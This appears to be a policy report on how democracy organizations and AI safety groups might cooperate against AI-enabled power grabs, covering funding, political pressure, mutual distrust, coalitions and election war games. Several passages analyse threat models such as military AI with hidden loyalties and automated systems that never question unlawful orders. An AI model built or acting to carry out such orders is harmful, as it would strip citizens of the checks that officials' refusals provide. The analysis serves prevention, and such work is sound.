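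Neither test measures whether AI could run a police force. A benefits office may also still buy a cheap system that makes terrible decisions, and the Michigan system did great damage even though it wasn't sophisticated. But people who set aside power grabs in 2025 because AI couldn't do skilled work can no longer rely on that reason.

The other main reply is that some harms cannot be remedied afterwards. Michigan's victims got some of their money back because courts and auditors were independent of the agency that had harmed them. After a successful power grab, the judges deciding on compensation might answer to the person responsible for the harm. This justifies some spending on prevention even if a power grab is unlikely. The right amount depends on how likely one is, which nobody knows precisely.

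Groups can do more than one kind of work. Suppose 5,000 people work on ordinary abuses of power and 50 on AI-enabled power grabs. Moving 50 people from the first group to the second would double the effort on power grabs and reduce the other work by 1%. The other work would suffer more than 1% suggests, because the best people to move would probably be the few who understand both AI and the law, and their present employers would find them the hardest to lose.

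Some policies would help with both problems. The table takes the four that had broad support among Packard's participants.

| Policy | Present harm it could reduce | Effect on a power grab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger privacy law | Sale of people's location records | Makes opponents harder to find |
| Openness about government AI | Decisions that nobody can explain | Reveals which offices are replacing staff, unless secrecy rules exempt them |
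| Bans on certain uses | Wrongful arrests after a false face match | Takes away tools for tracking protesters |
| Right to appeal | False accusations of fraud | Slight, though it may keep some officials in their jobs |

These protections are useful, but a group could win all of them and still leave the most direct routes to a power grab open. None would reveal a secret loyalty in a military system or make a robot refuse an unlawful order.

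### Is gradual disempowerment common ground?

Shevin and colleagues suggest "gradual disempowerment", which several participants had brought up, as a possible bridge between people who fear catastrophe and people who work on present harms. The term comes from Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that institutions serve people largely because the institutions depend on them.

In their account, people influence a government deliberately, by voting, and also simply because it needs them. A government that lives on oil money needs its citizens less, so it can ignore them more easily. One that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave similarly.

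Elections could continue. Politicians would still make the formal decisions, but they would rely on AI advice about which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Other institutions might not correct the problem, because companies that profit from automation could use the money to influence politicians and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could eventually lose the ability to meet even their basic needs, and that human extinction is a plausible result. They write that no one has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this process.

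This appeals to both sides because it starts with familiar things, such as lobbying and automated offices, and doesn't depend on an AI system suddenly turning against its developers. But a simple example suggests that the agreement may not last.

Suppose a state replaces its benefits caseworkers with AI that makes many mistakes. An advocate for claimants would object to the wrongful refusals. Kulveit and colleagues would object that the state has become less dependent on people. A researcher who studies power grabs would worry that the state has fewer officials who could refuse to cut off benefits to the governor's opponents. All of them could support a rule that keeps human caseworkers with the authority to overrule the AI.

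Now suppose the AI improves until it is fairer and more accurate than the caseworkers were. The advocate would lose the main objection and might even prefer the AI. The power-grab researcher might accept it too, if independent tests showed that it refused unlawful orders and no one person controlled it. Kulveit and colleagues would still object that the state depends less on people, and they would be more concerned than before because other agencies would now have good reason to copy the state. The three therefore agree mainly when the AI is bad, and they would need another basis for an alliance once it became good.

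People also use the term in different senses. One of Packard's participants applied it to people who gradually withdraw from civic life because AI therapists and private services meet their needs. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with institutions that no longer need citizens, even citizens who are still interested in civic life.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that such scenarios show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition because they include how one harm makes another worse, but leave out the strikes, political movements and changes of opinion that might slow the process. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and resist, though they spend much more effort on why resistance might fail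 than on how it might succeed. If Jedlička is right, democracy organizations are part of what the scenario leaves out, and involving them makes more sense than the scenario implies.

Jedlička also discusses a related account by Kasirzadeh (2025), in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations build up until society can no longer cope. This account may suit democracy organizations better, because they already work on most of these harms and could continue to. However, it ends in a general collapse rather than in one person taking control, so it gives little guidance on military command or on who controls an AI company.

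Rozenshtein's lecture on presidential power, published by the legal research institute LawAI, looks like a better basis for agreement on preventing power grabs. Its argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, so people who think superintelligence is a fantasy can still worry about the president it describes. It also concerns an office whose powers a court or legislature could limit. But it covers only the executive branch, so it would not unite anyone around the threat from a company leader.

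### Have they written about AI-enabled coups?

A web search in early December 2026 found no report devoted to AI-enabled coups from any major American democracy organization. This is only modest evidence that these groups have not taken up the subject, because the search did not cover all their publications and could not cover internal memos or private briefings.

The closest material came from scholars and smaller groups. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, discussed AI-driven power concentration in *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding*, an interview with ECPS, a European research centre on populism. The AI & Democracy Foundation, whose Aviv Ovadya took part in the Packard study, warns that AI will lead to "immense power concentration" unless institutions act quickly. Its main remedy is to involve the public in decisions about AI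 through organized deliberation.

The Ash Center's *AI for Democracy Movements* (2026) summarizes a December 2025 workshop on the subject held by Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab. The workshop is notable because many activists in this field avoid AI, though helping a movement use AI is different from preventing a coup.

A search for the word "coup" may also miss relevant work, because these organizations more often write about authoritarianism, surveillance or executive power. The Brennan Center's campaign to limit presidents' emergency powers would make some power grabs harder, whether or not its staff have AI in mind. But a general campaign against executive power may not prepare a group for machines that do the work of soldiers or civil servants. Its staff would need to think about that possibility before the government buys such machines in order to press for the right safeguards.

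## Money, political pressure and trust

Most democracy organizations have little staff time to plan for AI systems that no government has bought yet. Since early 2025, many have lost funding, and some have had to defend themselves against the government. Some also distrust the AI safety groups that want their help.

### American money for democracy abroad

The United States has long been one of the largest funders of democracy work in other countries. GAO's *Democracy Assistance* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, puts the total at about $14 billion for the fiscal years 2018 to 2023, or $2.3 billion a year. Most of it went through the aid agency USAID and the rest through the State Department.

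In early 2025 the Trump administration froze nearly all foreign aid and then cancelled most of it. International IDEA and the Global Democracy Coalition's *Survey on Impact of US Foreign Assistance Cuts on DRG Programming* (2025) counts more than 7,000 terminated awards and contracts. Democracy and human-rights programmes were cut more heavily than most, and all American election assistance ended. USAID lost 97% of its awards in this field and the State Department lost 51%, according to the Global Democracy Coalition, a network of democracy groups.

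The National Endowment for Democracy (NED) is a private foundation that gets almost all its money from Congress. Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025) puts NED's grants to civil society at $286 million a year. When the administration withheld its funds in early 2025, NED suspended support for nearly 2,000 partners, according to its *Statement on NED's Funding Disruption and Program Suspensions*. It sued and got its 2025 money back. Conservative members of both chambers later tried and failed to remove its funding from the 2026 budget, according to Devex's *Conservative push to defund US democracy org falls flat for now*.

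Congress has kept most of the wider democracy budget despite the cancellations. The Congressional Research Service's *Democracy and Human Rights Promotion in the Trump Administration's Foreign Policy* (2026) reports that lawmakers directed $2.175 billion to democracy assistance for 2026, a quarter less than the $2.9 billion for 2025, and left NED at $315 million. However, the executive branch does not always spend what Congress directs. In August 2025 the administration used a "pocket rescission", asking Congress to cancel funds so late in the fiscal year that they would expire before lawmakers had to vote.

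These cuts barely affect the budgets of the ACLU or EFF, which depend on private donors. They matter most for groups abroad that observe elections or investigate corruption. NED grants helped Chilean groups prepare for the 1988 plebiscite that Pinochet lost, and a similar group today would struggle more to find money. American foundations probably also receive many more requests than before, and proposals about a danger that has not yet appeared have to compete with them.

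### New money for AI and society

The largest new fund in this area is Humanity AI, which ten American foundations started in October 2025. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a five-year programme covering democracy, education, work, security and the arts.

The fund made its first pooled grants in May 2026. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) says that $8 million went to an initial group of organizations and that another $10 million would go to an open call. The recipients listed in the Ford Foundation's announcement of the same title include the Pulitzer Center, which received $500,000 to help journalists report on AI, and a project called AI Civics, which received $3 million and begins with community events in libraries. These grants may well give more people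 a say over AI, but they won't fund inspections of military systems for secret loyalties.

Other foundations are funding useful applications of AI. The Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and others plan to spend $1 billion over 15 years on AI tools for public defenders, social workers and similar staff, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence*.

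The table compares these sums with the only public grant round for work on AI-enabled power concentration that Hadshar knew of in September 2025. The budgets of the three democracy organizations are rough figures for the years just before 2025.

| Fund or group | Approximate amount per year |
| --- | --- |
| US democracy assistance abroad, 2026 | $2.175 billion |
| National Endowment for Democracy, 2026 | $315 million |
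| ACLU's national office and its foundation | $300 million |
| Humanity AI, average over five years | $100 million |
| Gates, Ballmer and partners, average over 15 years | $67 million |
| Brennan Center | $30–40 million |
| EFF | $20 million |
| Grants for work on AI-enabled power concentration | $4 million, in one round |

The figure in the last row excludes private money, but the true figure would have to be five times higher just to match EFF's budget. Public First, the super PAC network that favours AI safeguards, spent almost four times as much on a single congressional primary.

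The gap also means that a small change in priorities would have a large effect. If Humanity AI gave 4% of an average year's money for work on power grabs, it would match the $4 million. At $200,000 a person, including overheads, that would pay for 20 people for a year. The whole field had only a few dozen people in 2025.

### Lawyers with no time to spare

For a group like the ACLU, money is a smaller problem than the limited attention of its best lawyers. A crisis uses up that attention quickly, as one immigration case did in 2025.

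Early on March 15, 2025, the ACLU and Democracy Forward, a legal group that often sues the administration, sued to stop the government from deporting Venezuelans under a wartime law of 1798. The judge held a hearing that evening and ordered the planes to turn round, but they flew on to El Salvador. Three weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that the men had to bring their claims where the government was holding them, so the lawyers had to file new cases in one district after another. On April 18 they learned that more deportations from Texas seemed to be hours away. The Supreme Court stopped those shortly after midnight.

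A lawyer with a client on the way to the airport can't put that case aside to comment on contract terms for a system the army might buy in 2029. Putting the urgent case first is reasonable, but it means the contract work will be postponed for as long as emergencies keep coming.

Democracy Forward's 2026 report on American democracy covers 15 subjects, including health care, tariffs, schools and immigration. Data and technology share one chapter, the thirteenth.

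Few groups could do the technical work even if they had the time. EFF, CDT and the ACLU all employ technologists, but most democracy organizations are staffed by lawyers, researchers and organizers. Nobody seems to have counted how many employ someone who could read an AI company's safety tests and spot what is missing. Such people are expensive to hire because AI companies pay experienced researchers several times what a nonprofit can.

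Some tasks don't require technical experts. A lawyer can request a copy of a contract, or challenge the government's reasons for keeping it secret, without knowing how a model works. The shortage of experts hurts most when a group has to specify what a military AI system should refuse to do and how anyone would check that it does.

### Pressure from the government

Since September 2025 the administration has also investigated nonprofits and threatened their tax status. After the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was killed that month, President Trump signed a memorandum (NSPM-7) and an executive order directing agencies to pursue the funding behind domestic terrorism and "Antifa". In December, Attorney General Pam Bondi told law enforcement to identify the financial sponsors of "Antifa-aligned extremists".

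The worry about these orders is that they cover more than paying for political violence, which governments have good reason to investigate. The Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Raphael Warnock objected in a letter on the Senate Finance Committee's website (2026) that the orders treat opinions such as "anti-capitalism" as signs of terrorism. They were responding to a New York Post report that Treasury officials were drafting a plan to revoke the tax exemptions of left-leaning groups and wanted to carry out much of it before the midterms. The report named the Open Society Foundations, one of the largest private funders of democracy work, as well as the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Council on American-Islamic Relations.

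Some of the pressure has gone beyond planning. *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (Political Wire, 2026) cites a November New York Times report, based on an internal memo, that the tax agency had opened at least four criminal investigations as part of the crackdown. The pages the newspaper saw did not identify the targets or show whether the investigations were still open. *The IRS Has Launched at Least 4 Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (Walker, 2026) adds that tax officials looked at the financial records of people protesting outside an immigration jail in Newark, and that investigators used face recognition and a tattoo database to identify some of them. Civil-liberties groups have warned for years about combining these tools.

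In April 2026 a federal grand jury indicted the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil-rights group that tracks extremists. The main accusation is that the group deceived its donors by secretly paying more than $3 million to informants inside organizations such as the Ku Klux Klan (Wang 2026, *Southern Poverty Law Center Indicted on Federal Fraud Charges*). The group asked the court to dismiss the case as a vindictive prosecution. In August the judge refused because the group had not shown the necessary animus (Law360, *SPLC Bid To Get Charges Tossed As Vindictive Falls Short*). That standard is very hard to meet, so the ruling is weak evidence about whether the charges are true or why prosecutors brought them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the case as ongoing (*United States v. Southern Poverty Law Center*).

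### How a group can lose its tax exemption

Revoking a tax exemption normally takes a long time. Nonprofit Brief's *How the IRS Actually Revokes Tax-Exempt Status* (2026) describes an examination, an independent appeal, and then a possible case in federal court. Senior officials who ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer also commit a crime. IRS chief executive Frank Bisignano has testified that the president's attacks on opponents have "no influence" on the agency's work.

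Section 501(p) of the tax code would let the government avoid most of these steps. It suspends the tax exemption of any group the government designates as a terrorist organization. *Trump Eyes an Executive Order to Brand Nonprofits as Terrorist Organizations* (Executive Watch, 2026), from a newsletter very critical of the president, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that officials had spent months on an order using this section against American nonprofits. The White House had denied in April that it was preparing such an order. A group could not contest the designation on tax grounds. It would probably have to sue and show that it had no links to terrorism.

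Losing the exemption would be expensive. Suppose donors save 30 cents in tax on every dollar they give to charity, so a $1,000 gift costs them $700. If they lost the deduction and still spent $700, the group would receive $700 instead of $1,000, and would lose 30% of its income. Foundations face extra paperwork when they fund groups that aren't charities, and many would stop funding the group.

The threat may have an effect even if the order never comes. A foundation that expects an audit may avoid new and controversial projects, and a project on how a president might use robots to take over the country would be easy to drop. Foundations don't announce the grants they decide not to make, so this caution is almost impossible to measure.

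Courts have given some protection. Democracy Forward reports that every court to consider the president's orders against particular law firms struck them down. Nine other large firms made deals with the president instead of going to court, promising close to $1 billion in free legal work for causes the two sides agreed on. Nonprofits depend heavily on free help from large firms when they sue the government, so the orders may have done some damage even though they failed in court.

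### What charities may say

Ordinary tax law also limits political activity. Most of the American groups discussed here are charities under section 501(c)(3), or have a charitable arm. A charity may criticize a president's decisions, sue the government and publish research, but it may not support or oppose a candidate for public office.

Charities may lobby for or against legislation, within limits. A charity that opts into the clearest version of the rules can spend 20% of the first $500,000 of its budget on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000, and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A charity with a $2 million budget could therefore spend $250,000. A charity with a $17 million budget could spend the full $1 million, and one with a $170 million budget has the same limit, about 0.6% of its budget.

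Many large groups, including the ACLU, get round the limits on lobbying by charities through a sister organization that can lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction. A small AI policy group may not have the lawyers to set one up and keep the accounts separate.

The lobbying limits don't restrict most of the work that bears on power grabs. Lawsuits, amicus briefs and records requests don't count as lobbying. Asking the Pentagon to put a safeguard into a contract doesn't count either, but asking Congress to require the same safeguard does. The rules therefore most restrict advocacy for legislation, which would bind a hostile president better than a contract would.

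### OpenAI's subpoenas

Companies can pressure critics too. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One of the nonprofits was the San Francisco Foundation, which had joined the petition against OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI sent the subpoenas as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, and suggested that Musk might be behind some of its critics.

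*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, an AI safety group that supported a California safety bill, in August 2025, and also subpoenaed its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Another group, the Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted its communications with journalists and lawmakers. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in his lawsuit against OpenAI and that the company wanted to know about possible conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

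Companies in lawsuits normally demand documents from people who have joined the case, and it was reasonable for OpenAI to ask whether Musk had paid Encode. It is harder to explain as normal litigation why OpenAI would ask a watchdog for everything it has written to lawmakers. Whatever OpenAI intended, such demands burden a small group much more than a large one. According to Calvin's account, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI #15*, Encode had three full-time staff. If one of them spends a month on the documents, the group loses a third of its full-time staff for that month.

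An executive planning a power grab could send the same kind of demand to anyone asking awkward questions, and could slow them down without winning in court. Large civil-liberties groups have their own litigators, so they are much better placed to resist.

### Warning about every president

An AI-enabled power grab could come from a president of either party, and a warning is of little use if half the country ignores it. Many democracy organizations have spent years fighting Donald Trump. Democracy Forward's report repeatedly blames "the Trump-Vance administration" and refers to its allies in "far right policy circles". A reader who voted for Trump is unlikely to read much of it, even if the individual complaints have merit.

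When people see a group as partisan, they have less reason to heed its warnings. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of a president's new AI projects are dangerous to democracy. A hostile group objects to 90% of the dangerous projects and 80% of the harmless ones. A project it objects to has a 2.2% chance of being dangerous, barely higher than the 2% chance for any project. A cautious group objects to half of the dangerous projects and 5% of the harmless ones. A project it objects to has a 17% chance of being dangerous, so people have good reason to pay attention. But the cautious group says nothing about the other half of the dangerous projects.

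Strict neutrality also creates distortions. In 2025, under a Republican president, V-Dem recorded one of the largest one-year falls in democracy in its data for the United States. A group that tried to match each criticism of a Republican with one of a Democrat would have had to leave out serious abuses or exaggerate minor ones. It might also stay quiet in the months before an election, when a warning would matter most.

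The best answer is probably to publish a standard in advance and apply it to everyone, even if the results are lopsided. For example, a group could commit to opposing any military AI contract that does not require the system to refuse unlawful orders. It would then have to oppose such contracts under the next president too, even one its donors like.

Some groups have a record that makes such a promise believable, though opponents tend to judge a group by whom it sued most recently. In 2024 the ACLU represented the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group it mostly disagrees with, and won a unanimous Supreme Court ruling that officials may not coerce companies into punishing a group for its views. Lawyers from the Obama White House founded Protect Democracy, which has since hired conservatives such as Amanda Carpenter, a former aide to Senator Ted Cruz.

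### Why some groups distrust AI safety groups

The best-known criticism of the AI safety community's pursuit of influence comes from one of its members. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024) that the community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its strategies tend to increase its power, whatever its members' motives. Its members raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, recruit students, and prefer to hire people who already share their concerns.

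Richard Ngo thinks the AI safety community tends to act in ways that increase its own power, more than most advocacy groups do, because its members care a great deal about results, feel that time is short and others won't act, and concentrate on elites. Outsiders can't check anyone's motives, so they look at who ends up with more power and push back against them.

The community's ties to AI companies give outsiders more reasons for suspicion. Ngo points out that AI safety advocates helped found three of the leading AI companies. The community's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and the foundation's head joined the company's board. The investor Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to AI safety, led Anthropic's first big funding round. A civil-liberties lawyer could fairly ask whether groups that rely on these donors would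 oppose Anthropic if it became the danger.

Relying on a few donors is also risky. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from one couple, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Sam Bankman-Fried had promised large sums to AI safety before FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he founded, collapsed in 2022. He later went to prison for fraud.

Bankman-Fried was also the most famous supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Many AI safety groups grew out of it. Some of its members give great weight to people who may live in the far future, and a civil-rights advocate can hear that as a reason to neglect people who are suffering now. Not everyone who works on AI safety belongs to the movement, but outsiders rarely make the distinction.

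### The replies

Ngo acknowledges that nobody can change policy without seeking some power, and the ACLU also raises money and courts legislators. Ngo supports the claim that AI safety groups seek power more with examples rather than measurements. Concentrated funding is common on both sides. The Packard Foundation paid for both of the main recent studies of AI and democracy, and ten foundations control Humanity AI.

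A group's behaviour is better evidence of its independence than its list of donors. Encode and the Midas Project challenged OpenAI when it was the most valuable private company in the world. An industry front would have no reason to do that, so it shows they are independent of OpenAI. For groups whose donors have invested in Anthropic, a better test would be whether they criticise Anthropic.

Work on power grabs may also be the easiest part of AI safety to defend against the charge of seeking control. Ngo recommends informing the public and building mechanisms that keep power from becoming too concentrated, because people are much less likely to see such work as a bid for control. A proposal that limits the power of the chief executives of all AI companies, including those that safety advocates helped found, would be a more convincing reply to the charge than any statement about motives.

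Some AI safety proposals would concentrate power. Requiring a licence to train advanced AI might stop careless developers from building dangerous systems, but it would also let the government decide who may compete. If cloud providers had to report who buys large amounts of computing power, officials could use the reports to watch critics. Democracy organizations would be right to object to the details of such proposals, even if they trusted the people making them.

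### Doubts on the other side

AI safety groups seem to discuss their doubts about democracy organizations less in public, so some of these doubts have to be inferred from what the groups want. They want bipartisan support for legislation and access to whichever administration is in office, and they could lose both by publicly allying with a group that is suing the president.

A commenter on Ngo's post thought that even this caution might be futile. They argued that Ngo had underestimated how hard it is to keep AI safety out of party politics once voters care about it, because American elections make almost every prominent issue partisan. If so, AI safety groups would lose some support from one party anyway, and avoiding democracy organizations would protect them less than they hope. Evidence from the 2026 elections is mixed. The two AI super PAC networks fought their most expensive battle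 within a Democratic primary, where both leading candidates had campaigned on AI safety.

Another concern is expertise. A lawyer who thinks of AI as a faulty benefits calculator may ask for the wrong safeguards, or settle for a promise that a human will approve each decision when nobody could keep up with the system. Ngo argues that people will take advanced AI more seriously as it improves, so their competence matters more than whether they are worried today. By that standard, lawyers who can get a Supreme Court order after midnight are worth talking to even if they don't yet understand AI well.

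The two sides also disagree about open AI models such as Llama, which anyone can download for free. CDT has defended them as a check on the largest companies, while many safety researchers fear that criminals or terrorists will misuse the most capable ones. Both effects are real. Open models reduce the risk of a power grab by making it harder for one company or leader to have exclusive access to powerful AI, but they increase it by giving a president a system whose supplier can't refuse to let the government use it.

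## Forms of joint work, and how they could backfire

Democracy organizations and AI safety groups have worked together, mostly on things that require little trust, such as signing the same letter. Rehearsing a crisis together takes much more trust. The best-known crisis exercises involved democracy experts but were not about advanced AI.

### Public statements

Signing a statement takes a few minutes and commits the signer to very little, so statements attract the widest range of people. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counts more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”*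 (2025) reports that Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former aide to President Trump, both signed. It adds that Silicon Valley had ignored the institute's 2023 call for a six-month halt to AI training. Companies have also kept building stronger systems since the 2025 statement.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) goes into more detail, and one of its five themes is avoiding the concentration of power. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) describes how conservative, religious, labour and progressive groups wrote the declaration over several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. Its endorsers include Common Cause, Protect Democracy, Public Citizen and the AI safety group Encode, but not the ACLU, EFF, CDT or the Brennan Center.

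Anyone seems able to join the list of endorsers, which includes a travel site, a photographer and several duplicates. An organization's name on the list is therefore weak evidence that its leaders debated the text. Public Citizen's support is more certain, because both its co-presidents also signed as individuals.

The principles about power mostly concern companies. They oppose AI monopolies and bailouts and reject "unilateral corporate or government decree" on how AI transforms society. Several other principles require humans to stay in control of AI but don't specify which humans, so a president with an obedient robot army would meet that requirement. The declaration also says that AI must be free from "authoritarian interests", which comes closer to addressing this problem, but the signers would have to agree on much more before they could turn that phrase into a law or a contract term.

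Statements like these probably do more to introduce groups to one another than to change policy. The Future of Life Institute, which announced the declaration, had launched an advertising campaign a month earlier with a budget of up to $8 million.

### Campaigns to protect state AI laws

A legislative coalition is harder to hold together because lawmakers offer its members different compromises. The largest such coalition so far has opposed federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws.

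In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill. More than 140 organizations asked House leaders to remove it, according to Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure*. The House passed the bill with the ban in it, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Governors and attorneys general from both parties had also fought it, so the coalition deserves only part of the credit.

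That November, Congress considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill. More than 250 organizations objected, according to Demand Progress' *250 Orgs to Congress*. The signers of their letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (Demand Progress, 2025), include the Brennan Center, CDT, Common Cause, the Lawyers' Committee and two AI safety groups, Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI. Most of the letter is about present harms, such as discriminatory algorithms and chatbots that have sexual conversations with children. One sentence mentions cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the letter doesn't mention a power grab. Congress left preemption out of the bill.

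The president then acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise. Their draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading companies twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft could have split the coalition, since AI safety groups want audits and consumer groups want to keep state laws. But one safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as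 Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports, and unions and consumer advocates also objected.

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers of the very largest models. It would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits, incident reports and disclosure of risks. In November Trahan announced that the bill would instead set a "floor". If the federal floor were one audit a year and a state required two, companies would have to do two, whereas the July version could have blocked the state's rule. Trahan has not yet released the full text of the revised bill.

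The coalition's opponents have a reasonable complaint about conflicting rules. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. In January 2026 a rival coalition asked Congress for temporary preemption while Congress worked out a national standard (Americans for Prosperity, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations*, 2026). Giant companies can also comply with many different rules more easily than small ones can, so conflicting state laws could leave fewer companies in control of AI. CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035 is much less persuasive, because it relies on the association's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

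This campaign has probably done more against power grabs than the public statements, although its members had other aims. A president cannot repeal a state law or dismiss the attorney general who enforces it. The coalition helped preserve the states' independence without requiring a civil-rights lawyer and an AI safety researcher to agree on what AI will be able to do in 2030. But its members have agreed only on what Congress shouldn't do, and they have no common proposal for what a state should require of an AI company.

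### A community of legal scholars

Some legal scholars are attempting something slower. In their Lawfare agenda on executive-branch AI, they write that they have begun to build a community of scholars, analysts and practitioners around the subject. Its members don't need a common position, and they openly disagree about how large a role AI should have in government.

So far the main result is a list of research questions. One is how to prevent the misuse of powerful AI without concentrating power in the government, which the wider alliance has also left open. A community like this could produce model contract terms that several organizations trust, because people who disagree about AI would have tested them. The community will be less useful in an emergency if its members are all lawyers. Judges and lawyers know what an order should say, but they may not know whether a particular system could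 carry it out, or what officers would do while they waited for the order.

### Rehearsing the 2020 election

Scenario exercises require the most from participants, who must spend hours making decisions under pressure in front of people they may not trust. The law professor Rosa Brooks and the historian Nils Gilman founded the Transition Integrity Project in 2019 because they feared that President Trump might disrupt the next election. In June 2020 the project ran four exercises with 67 players, including former governors, campaign staff, journalists and officials from both parties. *Preventing a Disrupted Presidential Election and Transition* (2020), the project's report, describes how the exercises worked.

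Each exercise began with a different election result: unclear, a clear Biden win, a narrow Biden win, or a Trump win in the Electoral College but not the popular vote. Seven teams of two or three people played the campaigns, each party's elected officials, the federal workforce, the media and the public. A team could try anything. The other teams argued about whether it would work, and referees decided with the help of dice.

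Two of the four games ended without an agreed president on Inauguration Day. Trump's team began every game by casting doubt on the result, and in one game it had the attorney general seize mail-in ballots. The players found very few checks on the president from Republican legislators or political appointees, but individual refusals could be decisive. In the narrow Biden win, four Republican senators accepted the result, and the heads of the armed forces made known their loyalty to the Constitution.

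Much of what happened had come up in the exercises. Trump disputed the result, his allies organized rival electors, and his lawyers argued that the vice president could decide which electoral votes to count, a claim that players had made in the first game.

But the exercises were too pessimistic about the states. Players often persuaded legislatures or governors to send electors who contradicted the popular vote, whereas no legislature did so in 2020. Courts also rejected almost all of the Trump campaign's lawsuits. The project had warned that it had too few players from state government and had deliberately left out detailed legal strategy. A similar exercise about AI would need both.

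### The 2024 exercises

Brooks and Gilman used the method again in May and June 2024, with the journalist Barton Gellman and the lawyer Miriam Rosenbaum. Their Democracy Futures Project, hosted by the Brennan Center, ran five exercises about a second Trump administration. According to The New Republic's *I Helped Run “War Games” on Trump’s Plans. They Were Not Reassuring*, nearly 200 people took part in roles close to their own experience. Retired generals, for example, played generals. Players on Trump's side could use only measures he had said he supported. Two exercises were open-ended, and the others focused on immigration, domestic use of the military, and the president's powers to regulate and prosecute.

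Trump's players struggled to carry out their most ambitious plans in full. In one exercise an attempt to detain millions of migrants failed for lack of money and facilities, and in another both Republican and Democratic governors resisted attempts to take over their National Guard troops. The Bulwark's *Democracy Will Suffer a Relatively Quiet Death. We Simulated It* says that government employees slowed some of the worst abuses just by asking about budgets, logistics and legal authority.

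The president's opponents did badly. Lawsuits were too slow, and Trump's players sometimes ignored court orders. Trump's players also portrayed peaceful protests as riots, partly by using deepfakes, to justify mass arrests and military deployments. Activists distrusted leaders in Congress, and nonprofits competed for money and recognition.

Since then, the government has investigated nonprofits, as the players expected. But the findings on courts and protests look too pessimistic. Judges have struck down the president's orders against law firms, and when millions of people marched in October 2025, the government didn't use the marches to justify a general crackdown. A handful of games can show that an outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

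Automation would most weaken the finding about employees who ask questions. An AI system might never check who had authorized an order unless it was designed to. Cheap AI labour could also lower the cost of a large operation such as mass detention, though detention centres would still have to be built.

The project's leaders presented their findings to donors in August 2024, at an event announced in Democracy Funders Network's *Preparing for Authoritarianism* (2024). They also recommended emergency funds, legal and security help for people the government targets, and plans for nonprofits that lose their tax exemption. It is hard to say how many groups changed their plans as a result.

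One participant drew a different lesson, writing in The New Republic's *Here's How President Trump Would Run Roughshod Over Our Democracy* that the core conclusion was to get out the vote for Kamala Harris, because no effective "Plan B" existed. The organizers had described the exercises as nonpartisan, but a Republican official who read that article would have had good reason to decline the next invitation.

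### An exercise with AI in some of the posts

*It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests similar exercises on advanced AI for decision makers in government and industry. Coup scholars, litigators, election experts and AI researchers could run one together.

An exercise could feature a fictional president with no party who loses a close election and orders federal agents to take the ballots from two counties before an audit is complete. In this scenario, AI systems already do a third of the Justice Department's legal reviews, control access to federal buildings and arrange military transport. The players have to keep the ballots safe until the audit ends.

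The game should start a year before the election, because many of the useful decisions are made when the government buys its systems. Each organization would divide ten points among contract disputes, independent tests, audit staff and emergency lawyers. During the crisis, players would then see which of these had been worth the points.

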